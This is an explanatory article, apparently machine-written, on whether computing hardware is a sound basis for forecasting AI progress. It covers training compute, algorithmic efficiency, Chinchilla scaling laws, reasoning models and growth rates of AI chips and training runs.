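# Is Access to Computing Hardware a Reliable Basis for Forecasting AI Progress?

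## What is a hardware-based forecast of AI?

A hardware-based forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction of when AI will reach some level of ability, based on the computing power developers have for training it. The forecaster estimates how much computing power it would take to train such an AI, compares that with what developers use now, and calculates how long the gap will take to close at the present rate of growth. The roboticist Hans Moravec made such a forecast in 1988, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report of 2020 is a well-known later example.

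Hardware is an attractive starting point for forecasting AI because people can count it. Computing power has a natural unit, unlike the better data and methods that also improve AI. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays from a Stanford research programme, rates it as probably the easiest of these inputs to quantify. Forecasters disagree about how much hardware determines the speed of AI progress, and being able to measure it does not resolve that disagreement.

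### Chips, FLOP and the uses of compute

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights during training, a computer repeatedly runs examples (mostly text, for a language model) through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. The parts of each multiplication are independent, so developers run them at the same time on chips built for parallel work. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images.

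A FLOP, short for "floating point operation", is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. According to Our World in Data, which draws on a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, the highest estimate of training compute for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. About half of the notable models in that database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so the true record may be higher.

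The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 30,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra. The largest known data center, which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), would need about a week at peak speed. In practice it would take three weeks or more, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

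Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI estimates that the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents.

A developer can use its compute in three ways. The final training run produces the model that the developer releases. Experimental compute goes into research runs that test ideas before the developer commits to a final run. Inference compute runs a trained model, whether to serve users or to let it reason longer about a problem.

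Most hardware-based forecasts track the final training run, which accounts for a minority of developers' compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at 9.6% in 2024. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their totals, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so their share of FLOP is probably smaller than their share of spending. These totals exclude inference, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the 2024 share of research and development spending still held, final runs accounted for about a twentieth of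 OpenAI's compute bill in 2025.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Training FLOP alone don't determine how good a model is, because methods and data also improve. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method reduces the training compute needed for a given performance. A method that reaches the same score with a tenth of the FLOP has a gain of 10.

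Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If a training run uses 10^27 FLOP and its methods are ten times as efficient as those of the base year, its effective compute equals 10^28 FLOP.

The rate of the gain is far less certain than the rate of hardware growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates roughly 3.5× a year. A newsletter post from Epoch AI gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and notes that the guess might change from one day to the next.

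### What the forecast is a forecast of

A forecast also needs a milestone, such as transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI that did scientific research so cheaply that economic growth became several times faster would qualify. AGI is a single system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, including accounting, law and programming. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* calls AGI a vague target because the term doesn't specify whether the system must outperform the median person, the top tenth of people or everyone. The essay adds that a set of narrow programs could change the world before any single general system exists. AI Futures Project avoids some of the vagueness by using narrower milestones such as the "Automated Coder",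 an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff.

Researchers cannot yet directly measure progress toward AGI or transformative AI. The closest available measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This means METR expects GPT-5 to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the AI usually finishes several times faster than the expert. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than real work.

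Time horizons have since become too long for the original test to measure precisely. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human work week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, describes AGI's horizon as "infinite" because AGI could finish tasks of any length that people can.

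After choosing a milestone, the forecaster estimates its compute requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train an AI of that capability. For example, someone who thinks that training an automated scientist with today's methods would take 10^32 FLOP has set a requirement of 10^32 effective FLOP. Nobody can measure this number in advance. Cotra based it on estimates of the human brain. Epoch AI has derived it from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or training compute. AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's time horizons to a length at which it judges that an AI could do the job.

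### The basic formula

Suppose training compute grows by a constant factor each year, and algorithmic efficiency by another. Effective compute then grows each year by the product of the two. Setting its future value equal to the requirement and solving for time gives

years to arrival = ln(compute requirement / present effective compute) / (ln yearly growth factor of training compute + ln yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency)

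where ln is the natural logarithm. There are four inputs: the requirement, the present level, and the two growth factors. The logarithm turns the product of the growth factors into a sum, so a year of fast algorithmic progress can make up for a year of slow hardware growth, and the reverse.

This example uses 2026 as the base year, so GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is also its effective compute. The requirement is set at 10^32 effective FLOP, purely for illustration, which is about 106,000 times as much. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the example uses Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5× a year for algorithms. The formula gives 11.6 / (1.61 + 1.25), or about 4.0 years, which puts arrival in the autumn of 2030. As a check, effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year, and 17.5^4 is about 94,000, close to the required factor. Using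 the ends of the newsletter's interval for algorithms, 2× and 50× a year, gives 5.0 and 2.1 years.

Published forecasts refine this by letting growth slow down and by replacing single numbers with ranges. In a 2023 model, Epoch AI split training compute into the money spent on a run and the FLOP that a dollar buys. It capped spending at a share of world output and set a ceiling on algorithmic gains. It then drew each uncertain input at random many times and counted the share of draws in which effective compute had passed the requirement by a given year. The default settings produced a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 90th percentile of 2084, a spread that a single date from the formula doesn't show.

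### Four meanings of "access to hardware"

People who say that AI progress depends on access to hardware may mean any of four quantities, which grow at different speeds.

| Meaning | A recent value | Recent growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per FLOP | One dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023 | Performance per dollar up 1.49× a year | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| World stock of chips | About 20 million H100-equivalents | Computing power sold per quarter up 2.5× a year | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
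| One developer's share | OpenAI: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | About 4× in 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Largest single training run | GPT-6 Astra: about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5× a year for frontier language models | Our World in Data; Epoch AI |

The basic formula uses the growth of the largest training run. In the example above, that growth is 5× and the formula gives 4.0 years. A forecaster who mistakenly uses the growth of world chip sales, 2.5×, gets 5.3 years.

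Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in computing power used for training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× annual gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2× growth in computing power, close to the observed 5×. Most of the growth has therefore come from developers' willingness to spend more, which could stop for reasons unrelated to chip technology.

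Measuring a developer's share of the world's AI compute also requires distinguishing the chips it uses from the chips it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own huge fleets but give their AI laboratories only part of them. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A larger fleet does not necessarily lead to a larger training run. For example, OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in 2025, but Epoch AI has noted that GPT-5, released that year, took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

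### Correlation, causation and sufficiency

Arguments about hardware also tend to run together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that hardware correlates with progress. Records of many models' training compute and test scores provide direct evidence about this. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's research and development compute against the time horizon of its models from 2018 to 2025, and found that both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. But budgets and research staff also grew over the same period, and any two things that rise steadily will correlate. The correlation may still be enough for forecasting, as long as all these trends continue.

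To predict what happens if hardware growth changes pace, a forecaster has to know whether hardware causes progress. This can be tested by comparing models that were trained with different amounts of compute but the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with shared methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, time horizon rose with compute at roughly the same slope in both families. A single shared slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families. The researchers do not consider this decisive, because it rests on two families and the trend levels off somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

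Hardware might also cause progress indirectly, by improving algorithms. In its compute-based framework, Epoch AI notes that some ideas work only at large scale and that others take many compute-intensive experiments to find. In both cases, more hardware leads to better algorithms. The key historical question is whether researchers could have found the important advances with little compute. A group at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, concluded that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

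The strongest claim is that developers could reach transformative AI by scaling up a known design, with no further ideas. *Transformative AI and Compute* treats this as a real possibility. The basic formula has a separate term for algorithms, so it does not assume the claim, but a forecaster who sets that term to zero and still expects transformative AI does assume it. To test the claim, researchers would have to train one design at ever larger scales and see whether it keeps improving on the work that matters. A plateau would count against the claim only if nothing else was holding the model back. The levelling-off in Whitfill and colleagues' data shows how hard it is to rule out other causes. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the largest model had more compute but no more data. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the shared slope accounted for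 about 95% of the variation.

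## Why is computing power thought to drive AI progress?

People who believe that hardware causes AI progress, and does not merely grow alongside it, cite two kinds of evidence. One is the history of which research methods have worked best over the past seventy years. The other is experiments that measure how a language model's error shrinks as developers train it with more compute.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

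The best-known historical argument is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods able to use growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to plan each project as if the amount available were constant. If it were, adding human expertise would be almost the only way to do better. Some years later, far more computation is available, and the methods that can use it pull ahead.

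Chess is the clearest of Sutton's examples. Most computer-chess researchers tried to encode how people understand the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through a huge number of possible moves. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns which positions tend to win. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, and later abandoned them for neural networks.

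According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale. This argument is about which ideas succeed, so ideas such as self-play still matter. Sutton also notes that vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. The history supports the claim that major advances need growing amounts of computation, but it doesn't establish a rate of progress or show how long researchers take to find a method that can use the hardware. Sutton also picks cases where general methods won, without counting those where more computation failed to help.

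### OpenAI's "AI and compute"

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in total. Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years, would have produced sevenfold growth over the same period.

The post's central chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers systems from a 2012 image-recognition network to a 2017 Go program. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Where possible, it counted the operations in the network and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, assuming that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, which trained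 for five to six days on two graphics cards, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is more than enough to show a trend this large.

OpenAI named algorithms, data and compute as the factors behind AI progress. It argued that compute matters because more of it seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas of AI. The chart can't establish this because it doesn't measure performance. The selection of results is also a problem, since the fact that projects used a lot of compute doesn't show that they needed it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel saw the same trend as a reason to expect slower progress.

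OpenAI's own appendix lists important results that took little compute. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its training run used about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet, at a time when the largest runs used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. A small experiment was enough to reveal a very valuable idea, although developers got most of the value later by training transformers with far more compute.

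In the post, OpenAI also expected the trend to last several more years if the economic incentives were strong enough, but warned that cost would eventually limit it. Growth continued, but more slowly. If compute for the largest training run had kept growing about tenfold a year, it would have reached roughly 10^32 FLOP by 2026, about 100,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws provide the link between compute and performance that OpenAI's chart lacked. They start from a simple estimate of training compute:

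C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per parameter. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

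Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers calculate the loss by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among e^2, or 7.4, equally likely tokens.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

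L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even it cannot predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

The formula also tells developers how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Since D = C/(6N), the loss then depends only on N, and setting its derivative to zero gives

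αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, the two penalties are equal once each is multiplied by its exponent. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows with compute as C^(β/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are almost equal, so parameters and tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. The best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

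This contradicted a 2020 scaling law, which recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was far too large for its compute budget by the new formula. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The improvement came from a better method, mainly the way compute was split between model size and training text, and finding that split took hundreds of training runs.

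The published coefficients were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published numbers worse. The faulty fit implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one gives about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods and with Chinchilla itself. The corrected formula is

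L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### What ten times more compute buys

The formula gives a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With ten times the compute, parameters and tokens can each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor of 1.817 |
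|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

Ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7%. That is a third of the loss above 1.817, the floor that no model can go below. Another tenfold increase removes a third of what remains above the floor. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute, which is two and a half years of growth at the recent rate of 5× a year.

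Smooth curves like this are the main reason many researchers expect more compute to keep working. A developer can train small models, fit the curve and estimate the result of a much larger run before paying for it. These estimates become less reliable as the gap in compute between the small runs and the large one grows. *Noisy quadratic* models are one proposed replacement, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the Hoffmann formula on its original data. The formula described the full set of runs well, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicted the larger ones with an error that grew with the gap in compute. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 1,600 times Chinchilla's, so there is little reason to trust the formula's exact predictions for today's models.

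### From lower loss to useful ability

The argument for compute also depends on a lower loss making models better at the useful work people buy them for. Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla suggests that small differences in loss can matter a great deal. The corrected formula puts their losses only about 0.02 apart, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, covering 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to estimate how much of the score came from compute, the release period, the developer and everything else. Ten times more compute was associated with an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer, enough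 to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

Individual models' scores vary widely around this relationship. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and for 45% among the major developers. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and release period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Under the fitted relationship, two such models with the same training compute could score 50% and 78%. Training compute alone is therefore a poor guide to an individual model's score.

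Compute looks far more important at the frontier than among small models. The best model in the first part of the period was Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30.2%, and the best in the last part was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale. Estimated training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models, far more than even a 41-fold difference in efficiency. Small models vary much less in compute, so differences in method are more visible in their scores.

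The frontier result has two weaknesses. First, the researchers had to rely on outside estimates for large proprietary models, and their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is more than four times Our World in Data's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which was released a year and a half later. Scale was still the largest factor at the frontier when they left such estimates out. Second, extra compute appears to help large models less. Among major developers' larger models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of only 0.47 in log-odds. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would explain about 70% of the improvement between them, instead of all of it.

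A single exam is also a narrow test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Its method assigns each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, then adjusts these numbers until they best reproduce the test results. This can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The method uses no information about training compute, so any relationship between capability and compute comes from the data.

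In that relationship, each tenfold increase in training compute added roughly the same amount of capability. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, Ho and colleagues measured the gain from each tenfold increase within families of models that shared a training recipe. The gain averaged 0.39 units across three Llama families, ranging from 0.28 to 0.46. For comparison, GPT-5 scored about 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, and the best available score rose by 0.55 units a year. Growth in training compute of 5× a year would account for about half of that annual rise.

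Capability on this scale also tracks time horizon closely. A straight-line fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Based on that fit and the average Llama slope, ten times more training compute makes the time horizon about four times as long, with a range of 2.8 to 5.5 times across the slopes. Whitfill and colleagues' comparison within the Llama and Qwen families is consistent with this, though both results come from only a few model families.

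Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version of the measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual tests and the index, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. It also notes that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date, so the slopes within model families are better evidence of the effect of compute alone than a plot of all models.

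### Reasoning models and the acceleration of 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before answering. Developers usually make one by using reinforcement learning to train an existing language model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. The resulting model uses more inference compute on each question because it writes much more.

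Progress on several measures sped up around this time. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by 6 points a year with non-reasoning models and by 14 with reasoning models. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. It also reported a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six models. In 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and still found the faster pace.

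*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

The size and timing of the change are less certain. Epoch AI estimates an acceleration of 90% for its index, beginning in April 2024, and 40% for METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024. If the April date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, because o1-preview came out five months later. But a single breakpoint is hard to locate. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

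The tests may also exaggerate the change. Many of them cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. METR's tasks also favor these areas, so their agreement with the index is weaker evidence than it appears. The index's scale also depends on its statistical model, so ten points near the top may not represent the same improvement as ten points near the bottom.

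Comparing closely related models shows the effect of reasoning more directly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025. The "Instruct" version scores 139.0 and the "Thinking" version scores 144.8. Each gap equals about a year of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year.

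The differences within these pairs reflect both reinforcement learning and longer answers. A third DeepSeek model helps separate the two effects. In March 2025 the company updated V3 with reinforcement learning methods from R1, but the updated model still answers without a long chain of working. It scores 137.1, which suggests better training alone can produce more than half of the gain. The uncertainty ranges for the two versions of V3 overlap, so this is only a rough indication.

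Some forecasters expect the faster pace to be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase it many times over without building new data centers. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. On this view, reasoning models brought a one-time gain, and progress will slow unless developers find another method with as much room to grow. The index had shown no clear slowdown by mid-2026. Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 162.5, close to the 14-point trend.

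Sutton's argument fits these developments well, since reinforcement learning is a form of learning and a long chain of reasoning resembles search. Both let a developer turn more computation into better answers. But much of that computation happens outside the traditional final training run, so forecasts that track only that run miss it.

### Why training compute now describes a model less well

GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index, even though it took less training compute. A forecaster who ranked the two by training compute would put them in the wrong order.

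Reasoning accounts for part of the mismatch between training compute and scores. The same model can score differently depending on how long it works on each question, so one amount of training compute corresponds to a range of scores. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on how much compute the models used while reasoning. Including these models made progress at the frontier look less dependent on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

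Developers also deliberately train many models past the compute-optimal point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer with many users may prefer to train one on far more text. If a developer used Chinchilla's budget to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 2.03, which a model of the optimal size could reach with about a sixth of the compute. However, the smaller model would cost around a tenth as much to run as Chinchilla.

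A third difficulty is that models learn from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and many developers also use a strong model to write training text for the next model. The small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their main analysis of compute for this reason, but companies often don't disclose which of their models are distilled. The researchers say that even OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of its time, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

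### The 2018 case for effort and ideas

A critic of the compute-driven view argued in late 2018 that researchers behaved as if they had plenty of computing power and a shortage of ideas and engineering effort. Much of the critic's evidence came from DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University started in October 2017. Entrants competed to train a neural network to a set accuracy as quickly or cheaply as possible.

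On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition task, the baseline entry took 10 days to train and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, a team from the research group fast.ai had one entry that took 18 minutes and cost $35, making it about 800 times faster, and another that took 30 minutes and cost $14, making it about 80 times cheaper. Some of this improvement came from using more and newer chips. The fastest run used 128 Nvidia V100s, while the baseline used eight older K80s. But training time on a single machine with eight V100s also fell from 15 hours to 3 hours in four months.

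The winning teams mostly used known techniques that few other researchers had bothered with, such as training on small images first and then moving to larger ones. The critic reasoned that if training time had held the field back, everyone would have adopted such techniques quickly, and the standard software would have included them.

The way researchers chose training settings was further evidence of this. Before training a network, they have to pick values such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Many used a grid search, which tries every combination of the values on a list, although published methods could find good settings with far fewer runs. Wasting compute this way makes sense if compute is cheap compared with a researcher's time.

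The critic added that "computing power" covers several kinds of hardware, and AI progress may depend on whichever improves most slowly. OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2 used 256 GPUs but 128,000 processor cores to simulate the game, and the cores cost an estimated five to ten times as much as the GPUs. The price of renting such processors fell by only 45% between 2012 and 2017. Memory was another limit, because the largest amount available on one AI chip barely changed from 2014 through 2017, and the language model BERT needed chips with unusually large memories. But another team used memory-saving techniques to fit BERT on an ordinary GPU, so engineering could get around that limit too.

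Several people replied, and one objected that ImageNet was the wrong place to look for a shortage of compute, because researchers had essentially solved it and it needed about a ten-thousandth of the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Researchers did economize at the frontier, where compute was scarce. DeepMind, for example, had used an efficient search method to choose AlphaGo's settings. On this view, small experiments are enough to test many new ideas, but advancing the best results on hard, general problems still takes a lot of compute.

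Another reply was that much of the fall from 15 hours to 3 came from software starting to use the V100's special circuits for faster 16-bit arithmetic. The first entry had used 32-bit numbers. The critic agreed that this made the result less impressive, but pointed to Google's TPU chips, which had used a 16-bit format from the start. Training time on one of those had fallen from 12.5 hours to under 3, though some of that gain probably came from cleaning up code written for older chips.

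Others took a middle position, that engineering can replace some computing power, so a slowdown in hardware growth would cause a smaller slowdown in AI progress. One commenter thought the dispute depended on whether researchers can tell in advance which ideas will work. Good ideas are the scarce resource if they can, but compute for testing is scarce if researchers have many plausible ideas and most of them fail.

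Developers' spending since then fits the second description better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, mostly outside final training runs. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. A company with more compute than it could use would have little reason to buy so much more. This evidence covers only companies at the frontier, so it doesn't rule out discoveries made elsewhere with little compute.

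Developers also adopted many of the efficiencies that researchers had neglected in 2018. Training in 16-bit formats became routine, and scaling laws let a team choose the size of a large model from a series of small runs. Epoch AI reports that training compute for the leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, so developers put these savings toward larger runs instead of buying less hardware.

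The point about uneven hardware has held up better. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The critic had worried about bottlenecks, but this difference favors faster progress. Either way, a forecaster who counts only FLOP per second would misjudge how much work the new chips can do.

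## How fast is AI hardware growing, and what limits it?

Estimates of how fast AI hardware is growing range from 1.3× to 5× a year, mostly because they measure different things. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Quarterly sales of new chips are growing more slowly than the stock, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the training compute of the most notable models has grown 4.1× a year since 2010.

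### Growth rates that are easy to confuse

| Quantity | Unit | Growth per year | Period | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model training runs | FLOP in one run | 5× | Since 2020 | 90% interval 4× to 6×; few data on closed models after early 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Training runs of the most notable models | FLOP in one run | 4.1× | Since 2010 | Mixes many kinds of model | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
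| Chips sold per quarter | H100-equivalents | 2.5×, down from about 6× in 2023 | Since 2024 | Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant | Epoch AI |
| Installed stock | H100-equivalents | About 3× | 2025 | Of 20 million sold, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running at the end of the year | Epoch AI |
| Largest data center | H100-equivalents at one site | 3.3× | Since August 2024 | Rests on nine records | Epoch AI |
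| Capacity to run AI agents | Estimated output, allowing for memory and links between chips | 4.6×, against 2.6× for raw computing power | Year to mid-2026 | New index, one year of growth | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance | Peak computing power per dollar | 1.3× to 1.5× | Long-run average | Two Epoch AI estimates differ | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending | Dollars | Anthropic 4×, OpenAI 3× | Since 2023 for Anthropic | Anthropic's figure includes other infrastructure | Epoch AI |

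Annual chip sales are easy to confuse with the total stock of installed chips, but the two can grow at different rates. If the stock tripled in 2025 to reach 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million of those were new that year. If sales then grew 2.5× a year, makers would add another 33 million in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million, or 2.7 times the year before, ignoring chips that wear out. The year after, the stock would grow 2.6×. A slowdown in sales growth therefore takes a few years to show up fully in the growth of the stock.

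Epoch AI has also published a growth rate of 3.3× a year since 2022, which it fitted to quarterly sales, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Epoch describes this as growth in "total available computing capacity", although it is not a measure of the stock. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the same data, gives a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. The period includes the surge of 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just as ChatGPT created demand for it. The newer 2.5× leaves out the surge, so it is the better guide to the present. It may be slightly low, because Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin.

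Training runs have grown faster than any of the hardware they use. Developers can sustain this for a while by training for longer, spreading a run over several sites or giving it a larger share of their chips, but each of these methods has a limit.

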